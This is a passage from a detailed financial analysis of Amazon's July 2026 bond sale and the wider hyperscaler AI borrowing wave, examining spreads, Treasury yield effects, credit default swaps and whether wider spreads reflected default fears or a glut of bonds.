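Bank of America's note was more balanced than the quotations from it suggest. Gerut quotes the bank as saying that investors were "pushing back" and that the deal should bring "even more uncertainty." Gerut only paraphrases the bank's reassuring points, near the end of the article: the resistance wasn't too significant yet, investors had mostly expected the heavy spending, and demand was robust. Nine days later, Ma repeated both quotations and left out the reassuring points.

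The two halves are consistent because investors pushed back by asking for more yield, and enough of them bought once they got it. The bank wasn't one of the four that managed the sale, so it had no deal of its own to defend.

Other coverage that week drew a wider range of conclusions from much the same numbers. SiliconANGLE wrote on the evening of the sale that "demand ran hot". Informa Connect called the response "not a failed reception" but more measured than in March. Hoffman focused more on the borrowers, arguing that Big Tech companies had "hit the limits of their cash flows".

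IR+M asked whether investors were tiring of AI debt and answered, "We don't think so." It attributed some of the weak demand to that week's fall in technology shares, and thought the market was becoming "increasingly price selective". IR+M has an interest in this view because it earns fees by choosing bonds for clients, and it added that such a market favors managers who choose well.

The following week, strategists at JPMorgan, which had helped manage the sale, attributed the wider hyperscaler spreads to investors "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance", in a note quoted by Ma. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, was more concerned. He pointed out that hyperscalers' cover ratios had fallen from nearly five in February to below two in July, while the ratio for investment-grade bonds as a whole had fallen by only about half a point. By the end of the month, Colby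 Stilson, head of fixed income at Brown Advisory, had told Murugaboopathy that fatigue had already set in.

"Fatigue" and "price selectivity" would look the same on the day of a sale, since both mean fewer orders and a higher yield. Afterward, selective investors come back once bonds are cheap enough, so spreads should settle and then narrow a little, whereas tired investors stay away and spreads keep widening. The investment firm Sage Advisory told Murugaboopathy that each very large deal so far had pushed spreads wider "before they eventually stabilize and experience modest rallies". That record favored IR+M's view, at least up to July.

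### Why did other companies' bonds fall?

Amazon's new notes offered more yield than similar bonds investors already owned, and that alone was enough to lower the old bonds' prices. Amazon's old 30-year bonds probably had a spread of about 90 basis points that morning, compared with 110 for the new note. Sage estimates that the sale widened the spread on a 30-year Amazon bond issued earlier in the year by about 20 basis points, just enough to close the gap.

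The same reasoning applies more loosely to other hyperscalers. Before the sale, Alphabet's bond due in 2066 had a spread of about 86 basis points, and a comparable Amazon bond would have had one of about 105, a gap of roughly 19 that investors accepted. When Amazon offered a spread of 125 on its new 40-year note, the gap widened to 39, which gave some holders of the Alphabet bond a reason to switch. Selling that day widened the Alphabet bond's spread to 98, which narrowed the gap to 27.

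Some investors also had to sell bonds to raise cash. Most bond funds keep little cash, and they plan for the new bonds they expect. IR+M reports that companies sold $51 billion of investment-grade bonds that week, more than double expectations, so buyers had to find more than $25 billion they hadn't planned to spend. Anyone who wanted Amazon's notes without owning more technology debt overall would sell other technology bonds.

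The remaining reason is that traders expected more supply. If Amazon could return only four months after borrowing $37 billion in dollars, so could Meta or Alphabet. Dealers who hold bonds for resale don't want to have many of them just before a large new sale. Amazon's record Canadian sale in June had similarly led investors there to expect more hyperscaler debt, according to Bloomberg (2026).

Investors switching out of old Amazon bonds should widen Amazon's spreads most, while fear of more supply should widen every hyperscaler's. Both seem to have happened. Spreads on Amazon's long bonds widened by about 20 basis points, compared with a range of 6 to 15 for the group. But technology shares were also falling that week, so the sale may not have caused all of the widening.

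Selling didn't spread far beyond technology. A general fall in corporate bonds would have widened the average investment-grade spread, which was no wider on 9 July than at the start of the month. Losses limited to the hyperscalers' bonds would barely affect that average. If those companies make up about 5% of the index, a widening of 10 basis points in their bonds would move it by only half a basis point.

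Holders of the hyperscalers' existing bonds had paper losses that were large compared with the concession Amazon paid. Sage put the hyperscalers' dollar debt at over $360 billion, or about $335 billion without the July notes. If its average duration was about 8, like that of the July notes, a widening of 6 to 15 basis points cost the holders $1.6 billion to $4 billion on paper in one day. The 16-basis-point concession on Amazon's whole sale was worth about $320 million to the buyers.

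### Did Amazon push up Treasury yields?

Gerut reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose 8 basis points that day. Amazon's sale could have contributed to the rise, most likely through hedging.

Suppose a company plans to borrow $1 billion for ten years and fears that yields will rise before its banks set the price. It can arrange a rate lock, a contract that pays the company if yields rise. The bank on the other side usually protects itself by selling Treasuries. If yields rise by 10 basis points, the company owes an extra $1 million a year in interest, worth nearly $8 million today, and the lock pays it about $8 million. The managing banks may also sell Treasuries to protect themselves while they hold bonds they haven't yet sold.

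These hedges are temporary. The company buys the Treasuries back once it has priced its bonds, and the banks do the same once they have sold theirs, which pushes yields down again. The effect lasts longer when an investor sells Treasuries to make room for corporate bonds of the same maturity and doesn't buy the Treasuries back.

Amazon may have used rate locks in July, but other news was also moving Treasuries. Newsquawk's *TREASURY WRAP*, a daily market report, attributes the rise in yields "primarily" to oil. Iran had reportedly attacked several commercial ships, and the US then revoked licenses for Iranian energy sales. Newsquawk lists "potential rate-lock hedging" for Amazon as an added pressure. Treasury futures had also begun to fall the previous evening, according to *Bond Market Update* (2026). If Amazon announced the sale at about 7:30 a.m., as it had in March, futures began falling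 about twelve hours before the announcement.

The pattern of the day's yield increases across maturities gives a better test. Newsquawk lists the increase for each maturity, and the last column of the table gives an estimate of how interest rate risk was distributed across Amazon's fixed-rate notes. The estimate multiplies the size of each note by its duration.

| Treasury maturity | Rise on 7 July (basis points) | Share of the risk in Amazon's notes |
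|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.4 | none |
| 3 years | 5.6 | 5% |
| 5 years | 5.6 | 9% |
| 7 years | 5.8 | 9% |
| 10 years | 6.2 | 17% |
| 20 years | 6.1 | 16% |
| 30 years | 5.7 | 44% (with the 40-year note) |

If hedging for Amazon's bond sale had been the main cause of the rise in Treasury yields, 20-year and 30-year yields should have risen much more than the two-year yield. Instead, all of them rose by about the same amount, as you would expect if investors were worried about oil and inflation. If the ten-year yield would have risen as much as the two-year yield without the sale, Amazon accounts for less than 1 basis point of the ten-year rise. That estimate is probably too low, since oil shocks often move short-term yields more than long-term ones. An effect of 1 to 3 basis points seems plausible.

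The ten-year Treasury yield also rose slightly less than 8 basis points by the time Treasuries settled. The benchmark yielded 4.541% when Amazon priced its notes, 7 basis points above the previous day's settlement, so Bank of America may have used the day's high.

Yields didn't fall back the next day, as they might have if temporary hedging had been important. Morningstar's *U.S., European Government Bond Yields Rise* reports that the ten-year yield rose another 5 basis points, to 4.581%, after President Trump said the ceasefire with Iran was over. German yields rose by 8 basis points and British yields by as much as 13. Moves that large would have hidden a reversal of 1 or 2 basis points. So Gerut's phrase "helped lift" is fair, as long as readers don't attribute all 8 basis points of the previous day's rise to Amazon.

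### The later argument over government yields

A separate question is whether the hyperscalers' combined borrowing raises Treasury yields over months. Ma (2026) had addressed it in March, writing that the flood of corporate debt, led by Amazon's $37 billion sale, was forcing the Treasury to make its own bonds more attractive.

The market strategist Ed Yardeni made the fullest case in August, in a note quoted by Ma. US companies had sold about $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds by the end of July, 27% more than a year earlier. So much supply would normally widen corporate spreads, but they had barely moved. Yardeni concluded that it had pushed up Treasury yields instead, because money that goes into corporate bonds doesn't go into Treasuries. He added that private foreign investors had bought more US corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year.

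The evidence from foreign buyers is ambiguous, because the federal deficit or inflation might have led them to avoid Treasuries even without Amazon's sale. Although spreads across the market stayed narrow, the hyperscalers' spreads widened sharply in July, so investors were charging the AI companies themselves for at least some of the extra supply.

On 16 September, just after the ten-year Treasury yield reached 5%, the Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, told reporters that hyperscalers were raising money, that "the competition for capital is real" and that this competition partly explained the rise in yields. Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, notes that Warsh also cited a stronger economy and the Iran war, but not the deficit, the explanation most bond investors give.

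PIMCO called the effect of AI borrowing "overstated" and attributed most of the rise to the war and to investors' new expectations of rate increases. The index company MSCI objected for a different reason. Hyperscaler bonds once had spreads so small that investors could treat them almost as substitutes for Treasuries, but by September those spreads had widened to normal investment-grade levels. On that view, the bonds now compete mainly with other companies' debt.

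Hyperscaler borrowing could explain the rise in yields better than the federal deficit could, even though it is much smaller, because it is a newer source of borrowing. The deficit was heading for $2 trillion, eight times the $250 billion of bonds that Goldman expected from the hyperscalers in 2026. But the deficit was already very large before yields rose, while the hyperscalers had sold only $121 billion in 2025. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) still linked AI debt to higher interest rates in October, and in November Baird-Remba's *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (2026) reported that experts were still debating the effect.

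If Warsh and Yardeni are right, Amazon's spread understates what AI borrowing costs. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 39 basis points between Amazon's March and July sales. If hyperscaler debt caused even a quarter of that rise, it added about 10 basis points to the rate on Amazon's ten-year note, twice as much as the wider spread did. It would also have raised rates for the US government and other borrowers.

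## Did the wider spreads reflect fear of default or too many bonds?

On 7 July, the spread on Amazon's older long-term bonds widened by about 20 basis points, although the company published no new results or spending plans that day. Investors may have decided that Amazon was more likely to default, or they may already have owned as many of its bonds as they wanted at the old price. Greater fear of default would be bad news about AI, whereas a glut of bonds would mean only that Amazon has to pay higher interest to find buyers until it borrows less.

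Expected losses alone can't easily explain such a large move in one day. If bondholders lose 60% of their money in a default, the yearly chance of default has to rise by a third of a percentage point to add 20 basis points of expected loss. That increase is about equal to the average yearly default rate of BBB companies. Amazon's total debt was still only about one year's earnings, so another $25 billion can hardly have added that much risk. But spreads also compensate investors for things other than expected losses.

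### The parts of a spread

Part of every corporate bond spread covers the average loss from defaults. In *Explaining the Rate Spread on Corporate Bonds*, Elton, Gruber and colleagues (2001) called this part a "surprisingly small fraction" of the total. In their 1999 working version, they used past downgrades, defaults and recoveries to calculate the spread that would just cover average losses. Actual spreads, based on bond prices from 1987 to 1996, were much higher. State income tax, which US investors pay on interest from corporate bonds but not from Treasuries, explained part of the gap. The rest moved with the same factors that drive returns on shares.

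The tax part of the spread can be large. An investor who pays 4% state tax on the interest from Amazon's 2036 note gives up about 21 of its 80 basis points of spread. Pension funds don't pay the tax, so they keep the whole spread. But tax rates didn't change in July, so they can't explain why spreads widened.

The gap that remains after tax is mostly a risk premium. Suppose two bonds lose the same amount on average, but one is equally likely to default at any time and the other is more likely to default in a recession, when investors' shares are also falling. Investors will want a higher yield on the second bond, because its losses tend to come when they can least afford them.

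Investors also want compensation for the cost of selling a bond before it matures. Elton and colleagues put the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices at about 25 cents per $100 for actively traded corporate bonds and 5 cents for Treasuries. With those gaps, an investor who bought and sold once a year would lose 20 basis points more annually on corporate bonds than on Treasuries, while one who held them to maturity would lose almost nothing. This cost can rise quickly if dealers are reluctant to buy. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026) reports that dealers were already showing signs of strain, and says the Federal Reserve is unlikely to step in if investors start selling heavily.

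Changes in spreads are harder to explain than the existence of spreads. Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Spencer Martin found in 2001 that standard measures of credit risk and market conditions explained only about a quarter of monthly changes. Most of the unexplained changes affected many bonds at once, and they attributed these to supply and demand within the bond market.

In 2012, Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek developed a way to measure this unexplained part. *The Role of Financial Factors in Economic Fluctuations*, an NBER article by Gilchrist, describes their attempt to separate borrowers' credit risk from bondholders' willingness to bear it. They estimated how much of each bond's spread reflected the borrower's risk of default, subtracted it, and averaged what was left, which they call the "excess bond premium". When it rises, investors want more yield for taking the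 same risk.

If investors had become more fearful in general, that premium would have risen on all kinds of corporate bonds. The average investment-grade spread hardly moved in early July, so the change was specific to technology companies.

### What would 80 basis points imply about default?

If the whole spread on Amazon's ten-year note covered expected losses, it would imply a fairly high risk of default. With a recovery of 40%, bondholders lose 60% of their money, so the yearly chance of default *p* would satisfy:

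0.80% = *p* × 0.60

That makes *p* about 1.33%. The chance of a default within ten years would be 1 − (1 − 0.0133)¹⁰, or about 12.6%.

Highly rated companies have defaulted far less often than Amazon's spreads would imply if they reflected only fear of default. S&P Global reports that 0.34% of companies with its top rating, AAA, have defaulted within five years. The 55-basis-point spread on Amazon's five-year note would imply a default rate of 4.5%, about 13 times as high. The spread on the three-year note would imply 2% over three years, more than double the 0.91% that S&P reports for BBB companies.

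Bondholders would lose an average of about 4 basis points a year at the AAA rate and about 18 at the BBB rate. Amazon's rating is between the two, so expected losses probably account for less than a quarter of the spread on the ten-year note.

Companies rarely go straight from a high rating to default. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) shows that of the 130 companies that had a rating at the start of 2024 and defaulted that year, 97 started the year in the CCC/C category. A buyer of Amazon's 2036 note has more reason to worry about a downgrade than a default, because a downgrade would lower the note's price long before Amazon missed a payment.

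These records are an imperfect guide to Amazon's risk because they average over four decades and every industry, and no group of AA companies has ever spent several hundred billion dollars a year on AI data centers. Investors could reasonably think Amazon is riskier than the average AA company of the past, but they would have to think it many times riskier for default losses to explain the whole spread.

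### Why investors may have had enough bonds

The strongest sign of a glut is the new-issue concession, the extra yield a new bond pays over a similar old one. Amazon's new 30-year note pays 20 basis points more than a similar old note. Fear of default can't explain that gap, because the notes rank equally and if Amazon defaults on one it will almost certainly default on the others. Murugaboopathy reports that the median concession on hyperscalers' bond sales rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026.

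Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), an interview with two of the bank's credit specialists, explains why investors might resist buying more bonds even if they trust the borrowers to repay. Amanda Lynam, who leads credit strategy research, calculates that the hyperscalers could borrow roughly another $2 trillion and still have reasonable debt levels for investment-grade companies. But she thinks investors would reach their limits on holding any one company's bonds long before that.

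Lynam uses banks as a guide to those limits. The three largest borrowers in the US investment-grade market are banks, and none has more than $175 billion of bonds in the main Bloomberg index or makes up more than 2.3% of it. If all five hyperscalers grew to that size, they could add about $510 billion of debt.

The hyperscalers could use up much of that room by the end of 2027. Goldman's forecasts imply that they will sell about $456 billion of new bonds from 7 July 2026 to the end of 2027. Those bonds would fill nearly 90% of the room if all were in dollars, or about 60% if a third were in other currencies, as in the first half of 2026. Repayments of old bonds would free up some room.

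Lynam says some of Goldman's clients consider even the bank comparison too generous. Many already own a lot of technology shares and want to limit their total exposure to AI. Hyperscalers' bonds also tend to have longer durations than banks' bonds. According to Zach Ablon, who heads Goldman's credit sales desk, Amazon went from the 20th-largest borrower in the investment-grade index to the largest in a year, when debt is weighted by duration. Companies building or financing AI had sold 40% of the year's investment-grade bonds with maturities of at least 15 years.

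Fewer insurers, the usual buyers of 30-year bonds, were placing large orders. In the first quarter, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year notes in a large AI-related sale, Ablon says. By the end of the second quarter, about half as many did. Ablon thinks some were reaching their limits, but also says investors may find it easier to judge a company over three to ten years than over 30, noting that Amazon was selling books online 30 years ago. The second reason is a worry about credit, though a much milder one than expecting Amazon to fail.

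Goldman helped manage the July sale and earns fees from large bond sales, so it has an interest in saying that borrowers can raise the money and no obvious reason to exaggerate investors' reluctance.

### The incentive to wait

A fund with plenty of room for Amazon's bonds may still wait to buy them. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* quotes John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group who, like Bessent, doubts that the companies care much about paying another 50 or 100 basis points. If they keep selling bonds regardless, Queen says, even bonds that look cheap now are "going to be a better deal down the road".

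A fund that expects spreads to widen even a few basis points by autumn does better to hold Treasuries for now. Amazon's 30-year note yields 110 basis points a year more than a Treasury, or about 0.28% over three months. Because the note has a duration of 13.6, a widening of only 2 basis points would cancel that gain. For the ten-year note, the figure is 2.6 basis points.

If enough funds make the same calculation, orders fall and Amazon has to offer the wider spread they expected. The funds that waited get a better price, even though nobody has changed their mind about Amazon's ability to pay. The process can also reverse. Once investors believe spreads have peaked, they have a reason to buy quickly, because waiting costs them income.

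In late November, Invesco was still keeping cash to invest as bonds became cheaper, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Matt Brill (2026), who runs the firm's North American investment-grade credit. Brill wrote that yields on AI debt might already be a "generational opportunity". He and Queen both buy bonds professionally, so they benefit when borrowers have to offer higher yields on new debt. But their funds may lose money on AI bonds they already own if prices fall, which gives them a reason not to talk prices down too far.

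Investors have more reason to wait when they are uncertain about the next bond sale. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*, Baird-Remba (2026) reports that credit strategists saw several years of poorly signaled borrowing as a strain on investors' portfolios. Lynam suggests that companies could reassure investors by committing to stay out of the bond market for a few quarters. Amazon's July message was a weak form of that commitment.

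### How much AI debt was there?

Published totals for 2026 range from $132 billion to nearly $500 billion, mainly because they cover different borrowers and different kinds of debt. The smallest, from Baynes (2026), a strategist at the fund manager Vanguard, covers US bonds sold by the five hyperscalers up to 31 July. Amazon's two sales of dollar bonds came to $62 billion, and Meta and Oracle sold $25 billion each. Microsoft sold none, which leaves $20 billion for Alphabet.

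Murugaboopathy's figure of $194 billion also includes bonds in other currencies. Amazon accounts for about $30 billion of the $62 billion difference. Alphabet probably accounts for most of the rest, since Brill reports that it had sold about $35 billion of bonds in foreign currencies by late November.

Adding $25 billion each for Nvidia and SpaceX gives $244 billion, the total in TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026). Gerut cites Bank of America's figure of $270 billion for AI-related bond sales, which probably also includes some smaller companies. TTNews reports Bloomberg's figure of $335 billion for AI-linked debt sales worldwide. Goldman's estimate also includes loans and the debt of companies below investment grade.

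| Source | Total in 2026 | Borrowers | What it counts | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baynes | $132 billion | Five hyperscalers | US bonds | 31 July |
| Murugaboopathy | $194 billion | Four hyperscalers | Bonds in all currencies | 7 July |
| TrendForce | $244 billion | The same four, Nvidia and SpaceX | Bonds in all currencies | 9 July |
| Bank of America | $270 billion | AI-related companies | Bonds | Early July |
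| Bloomberg | $335 billion | AI-linked companies | Debt sales worldwide | 7 July |
| Goldman Sachs | Nearly $500 billion | AI-related companies | Bonds and loans worldwide | Early August |

Two other totals are easy to confuse with these. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) gives $302 billion for the five hyperscalers up to 22 July, but that includes about $85 billion from Alphabet's sale of new shares. Without it, the total would be about $217 billion. Fortune (2026) reports S&P Global's count of $225 billion for the hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia.

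The right total depends on the investor. A fund that limits its holdings of Amazon needs to know how much Amazon has borrowed. One that limits its exposure to AI must also count borrowing by other AI-related companies, so SpaceX's sale in June left it less room for Amazon's in July, even though the two companies have little in common as borrowers.

Investors may also want a larger risk premium as AI debt grows. Baynes points out that the new bonds depend on the same AI investment that has been driving the stock market, so they offer less protection if shares fall. An investor who already owns plenty of AI shares and bonds takes on more risk with each additional one, even if Amazon's chance of default stays the same. Too many bonds can therefore raise the risk premium, so the two explanations partly overlap.

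### Credit default swaps and the case for weaker credit

The price of a credit default swap is another measure of credit risk. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly premium, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the loss on a fixed amount of its debt. In May, five years of protection on $10 million of Meta's debt cost about $73,000 a year, or 73 basis points, according to The Star's *Hyperscaler debt flood fuels derivatives bonanza* (2026). If Meta defaulted and its bonds fell to 40% of face value, the seller would pay $6 million.

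A company can issue many bonds without creating any new credit default swaps, so a swap's price should depend less on bond supply and more on credit risk than a bond's spread does. The table below shows swap prices on 17 July from MUFG (2026). The last column shows the chance of default within five years, assuming that the price covers only expected losses and that bondholders recover 40% of what they are owed. Sellers also charge a risk premium, so these figures overstate the chance of default.

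| Borrower | S&P rating | Five-year swap (basis points) | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 48 | 3.9% |
| Investment-grade index | A- (average) | 51 | 4.2% |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 57 | 4.7% |
| Amazon | AA | 57 | 4.7% |
| Meta | AA- | 76 | 6.2% |
| Oracle | BBB- | 189 | 14.8% |

Credit default swaps on Amazon cost more than those on the average investment-grade company, despite Amazon's higher rating. Oracle, by contrast, had unexpectedly been cut by S&P to the lowest investment-grade rating on 9 July, and the price of its swaps had roughly quadrupled since the previous September. By October, swaps on CoreWeave implied a more than 60% chance that it would default within five years, according to an article quoted by Econbrowser.

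Torsten Slok of Apollo thinks hyperscalers' swap prices show real doubts about their credit. On 29 July, he wrote in *The Market Is Asking Questions* (Slok, 2026) that investors wanted to know whether and how quickly spending on AI would pay off. If revenue arrives too slowly, chips and servers may lose much of their value before they earn back their cost.

In September, Slok argued in Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story* that hedging by bond dealers did not explain the rise in hyperscalers' swap prices. Dealers may buy swaps to protect themselves until they resell new bonds, so heavy bond sales could push up swap prices without any change in credit risk. *Chief Investment Officer* reports that Slok cited banks, which sell more bonds than any other industry but whose swap prices had stayed steady. Slok concluded that "what the market is repricing is hyperscaler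 credit fundamentals".

The comparison with banks is good evidence against that kind of hedging, but much weaker evidence about another kind, which Bloomberg described in May in the article carried by The Star. Banks limit how much they can lose if any one company defaults, counting both loans and derivatives. When they approach the limit for a hyperscaler, they can buy swaps on that company, which lets them lend it more or manage more of its bond sales.

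Foreign borrowing adds to this demand. A hyperscaler that sells bonds in euros may arrange a currency swap with a bank to turn the debt into dollars. If exchange rates move in the bank's favor, the company owes it money under the contract, and the bank may buy credit default swaps in case the company can't pay. Matt Mandell, who runs Bank of America's US trading in swaps on single companies, said much of the demand came from the bank departments that manage this risk.

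These purchases could raise the price of swaps on hyperscalers' debt without affecting the price of swaps on banks' debt. The hyperscalers' borrowing had suddenly surged, so lenders were reaching limits that hadn't mattered before. Banks have always borrowed heavily, and lenders had already adjusted to that. A better comparison would be with another industry whose borrowing had also surged but whose future profits nobody doubted.

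The swap market is small enough for such buyers to move prices. Trading in swaps on Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle came to $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $759 million a year earlier, though these figures understate the largest trades. The hyperscalers had more than $360 billion of dollar bonds outstanding after the July sale. The market for Meta swaps had existed only since the previous October, so there was little history for judging what a normal price would be.

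Some hedge funds thought the banks were overpaying for default protection. Andrew Weinberg of Saba Capital Management, which sells such protection on hyperscalers, called the market "inefficient" and said swaps on AA companies offered their best opportunity in a long time. Saba profits from the trade, so Weinberg has an interest in saying so. If he was right, sellers should have pushed prices down, unless they too had limits on how much risk they could take.

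Other buyers were worried about AI. Hedgeweek's *Saba Capital ramps up Big Tech CDS selling* reports that several large asset managers had bought protection too, including at least one private credit fund. Some investors use swaps to offset possible losses on AI shares. They don't need to believe that Amazon will default, because the swap gains value as soon as other investors become more worried. This hedging reflects doubts about AI, but it makes the chance of default implied by swap prices a poor forecast.

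### Are the companies earning enough to carry the debt?

Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thinks worries about falling credit quality may be overblown. Betancourt argues that much of the new debt comes from companies with little existing debt and rising earnings, according to the publication Chief Investment Officer. (Another part of JPMorgan helped manage Amazon's sale.) Analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's wrote in a July report, quoted by Axios, that credit measures were "still very strong for most of these companies" but that the structure of their balance sheets was changing.

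Brill's figures support Betancourt's view. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) by $323 billion, or $1.13 of new debt for every extra dollar of yearly earnings. By comparison, Lynam considers total debt of up to three times earnings reasonable for an investment-grade company. At 5.4%, the average rate on Amazon's July notes, interest on the new debt would be about $20 billion a year, or 6% of the extra EBITDA.

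EBITDA makes companies that spend so much on equipment look financially stronger than they are. It excludes capital expenditure, so it can grow rapidly while free cash flow turns negative, as Amazon's did by June. It also excludes depreciation. If chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, the company has to replace them to keep earning the same amount, and it can't use that money to repay lenders.

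Reported debt is also incomplete. Brill notes that companies are raising significant additional money through special purpose vehicles and similar arrangements. Fortune reports that some analyses have found rapid growth in the five companies' "hidden debt". Adding those obligations would raise the $1.13 by an amount that depends on which leases and guarantees count as debt.

Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029. That forecast assumes EBITDA grows 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling. If growth is much slower, the companies will have to borrow for longer or cut their spending. Brill worries most that they will build more than customers want, even if they can still pay their debts.

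None of this suggests that Amazon was close to trouble in July. The strongest argument that weaker credit widened the spreads is that investors can't know how much the companies will borrow or what their data centers will earn. Many of Amazon's new bonds will still be outstanding long after AI spending has either paid off or failed.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The best test is to compare a company's bond spread with the price of credit default swaps on its debt. Traders call the swap price minus the bond spread the "basis". Fear of default should raise both by about the same amount and barely change the basis. A glut of bonds should raise the bond spread more, which lowers the basis. Heavy demand for hedges should raise the swap price more, which raises the basis.

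S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) found that the basis on Meta's five-year debt ranged from about zero to minus 37 basis points. Meta's bonds usually paid a spread larger than the cost of insuring them against default through swaps, which is what a glut of bonds would produce. But bond and swap spreads tended to move in the same direction, so changing views of credit risk probably mattered too. S&P published these figures in April, before Amazon's July sale.

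A rough calculation for Amazon gives a similar result. Its five-year note sold at 55 basis points over Treasuries. Traders usually compare the price of credit default swaps with a bond's spread over the fixed rate that investors can get in exchange for SOFR. For three-year debt, that rate was about 18 basis points below the Treasury yield. If the gap was the same at five years, the note's spread over that rate was about 73 basis points. Ten days later, Amazon's credit default swaps cost 57 basis points, so the basis was about minus 16. Roughly a fifth of the spread therefore seems to have compensated investors for something other than credit risk, and the share would be larger if banks' hedging had pushed up the swap price.

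By contrast, spreads on SpaceX's five-year bonds had widened by 32 basis points between their sale in June and 17 July, while spreads on its five-year credit default swaps had widened by 48, according to MUFG. A larger supply of bonds alone wouldn't make the swaps widen more than the bonds, so either investors had become more worried about SpaceX or many of them wanted to hedge.

A company that defaults will normally default on its dollar and euro bonds alike, so fear of default should widen spreads in both currencies. MUFG found that spreads on dollar technology bonds had widened relative to the overall market, while those on euro and sterling technology bonds had moved more closely with it. This favors the supply explanation, because most of the new bonds were in dollars. The evidence is only moderate, since each index contains different technology companies and the sterling index includes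 few of them.

Comparing maturities doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. Between March and July, Amazon's spreads rose only on maturities of seven years or more, as you would expect if investors had too many long bonds. But doubts about AI in the 2030s would also affect long bonds most. Murugaboopathy's median spread for maturities of more than 20 years rose by 9.5 basis points between 2025 and 2026, but the medians for shorter bonds rose about as much.

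Share prices are a better guide to timing, because if investors fear that AI spending won't pay off, hyperscalers' spreads should widen when their shares fall. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* reports that credit spreads at first reacted only modestly to the fall in AI shares, but that the link became much stronger after 21 July. So a glut of bonds probably explains most of the widening on the day of Amazon's sale, and doubts about AI probably played a larger part two weeks later.

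A slowdown in capital expenditure would best test the two explanations. Ablon thinks hyperscalers' bonds could then rally because the companies would need to borrow less. A rally would fit the supply explanation, especially if earnings had not improved. If spreads widened instead because customers were canceling orders, investors would have been right to worry about more than the number of bonds.

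## What happened to AI borrowing after July?

The hyperscalers sold more bonds in 2026 than the roughly $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast in July. They had sold $194 billion by 7 July, and the sales described below took the total to about $296 billion by the end of November. Amazon sold another $13 billion on 1 December. Some of this borrowing cost much more than it had in the spring, but the increase varied widely between companies.

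### From the July selloff to Alphabet's August sale

Hyperscalers' spreads widened by 27 basis points in July, including 6 to 15 on the day of Amazon's sale. Much of the rest probably came after 21 July, when the bonds began to fall along with AI shares.

A $12.5 billion bond sale tied to Meta's Texas data center then drew weak initial demand. Brill writes that lenders now prefer completed projects to ones under construction and want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral. You would expect that caution to appear first in bonds for a single data center.

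Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar bonds on 6 August. Price talk on the longest-dated bond was near 155 basis points over Treasuries, about 10 more than the opening price talk on Amazon's 40-year note a month earlier, although Alphabet has the higher credit rating. No other blue-chip hyperscaler sold investment-grade dollar bonds for the next 12 weeks, according to 张's *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市，拟筹资至少250亿美元，盘前涨幅收窄至1.3%*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

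### Amazon's first sterling bonds

Amazon's next bond sale was its first in British pounds. Bahceli reports in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale* that the company raised £4.25 billion ($5.76 billion) on 9 September, slightly more than it had planned. Orders peaked at around £12 billion and ended at £10.65 billion, or 2.5 times the amount sold.

Alphabet's sale of £5.5 billion of bonds in February had drawn orders for five times that amount. Gordon Shannon of TwentyFour Asset Management attributed the difference to investors' concern about how much the hyperscalers keep borrowing, and said the result showed that "demand is not unlimited". But Alphabet's sale was the first by any hyperscaler in sterling, so British funds owned no similar bonds in their own currency. It also included a rare 100-year bond, which may have attracted buyers with little interest in shorter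 ones.

Amazon's July sale lost a third of its orders as the spread came down and finished with orders for 1.6 times the amount it needed. The sterling sale lost only about a tenth of its orders. It was less than a quarter of the size, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that investors felt better about Amazon, but they were clearly still lending to it.

The spreads on Amazon's sterling bonds were 53 basis points over British government bonds for the three-year bond, 75 for the six-year, 90 for the 12-year and 93 for the 19-year, according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026). Amazon will pay about 6.7% on the 19-year bond, compared with the roughly 5.8% the British government would have paid at that maturity.

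### How did the July bonds trade afterward?

By late October, the spread on Amazon's longest bonds was somewhat wider than in July, when Amazon sold its 40-year note at about 125 basis points. On 29 October, Microsoft's banks opened the sale of a 40-year note with price talk of up to 135 basis points. That matched the level of comparable Amazon and Alphabet bonds, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026).

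Amazon's spreads probably did not widen steadily between those dates. Atkins (2026) reports in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* that the spread on an old Microsoft bond due in 2057 had widened by about 15 basis points during October alone. If Amazon's long bonds moved by the same amount, their spread at the start of October was around 120 basis points, a little narrower than at issue. Buyers would then have seen spreads widen in July, recover by the end of September and widen again in October. That fits the pattern Sage Advisory had described after earlier large sales better than it fits the idea that investors had given up on the bonds.

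Higher Treasury yields hurt the holders more than the wider spread did. The old Microsoft bond yielded 6.07% at a spread of 74 basis points, which implies that long Treasuries yielded about 5.33%, up from roughly 5% when Amazon sold its notes. At a spread of 135 basis points, Amazon's 2066 note would have yielded 6.68%. With its 6.25% coupon, the note would have been priced at about $940 per $1,000 of face value.

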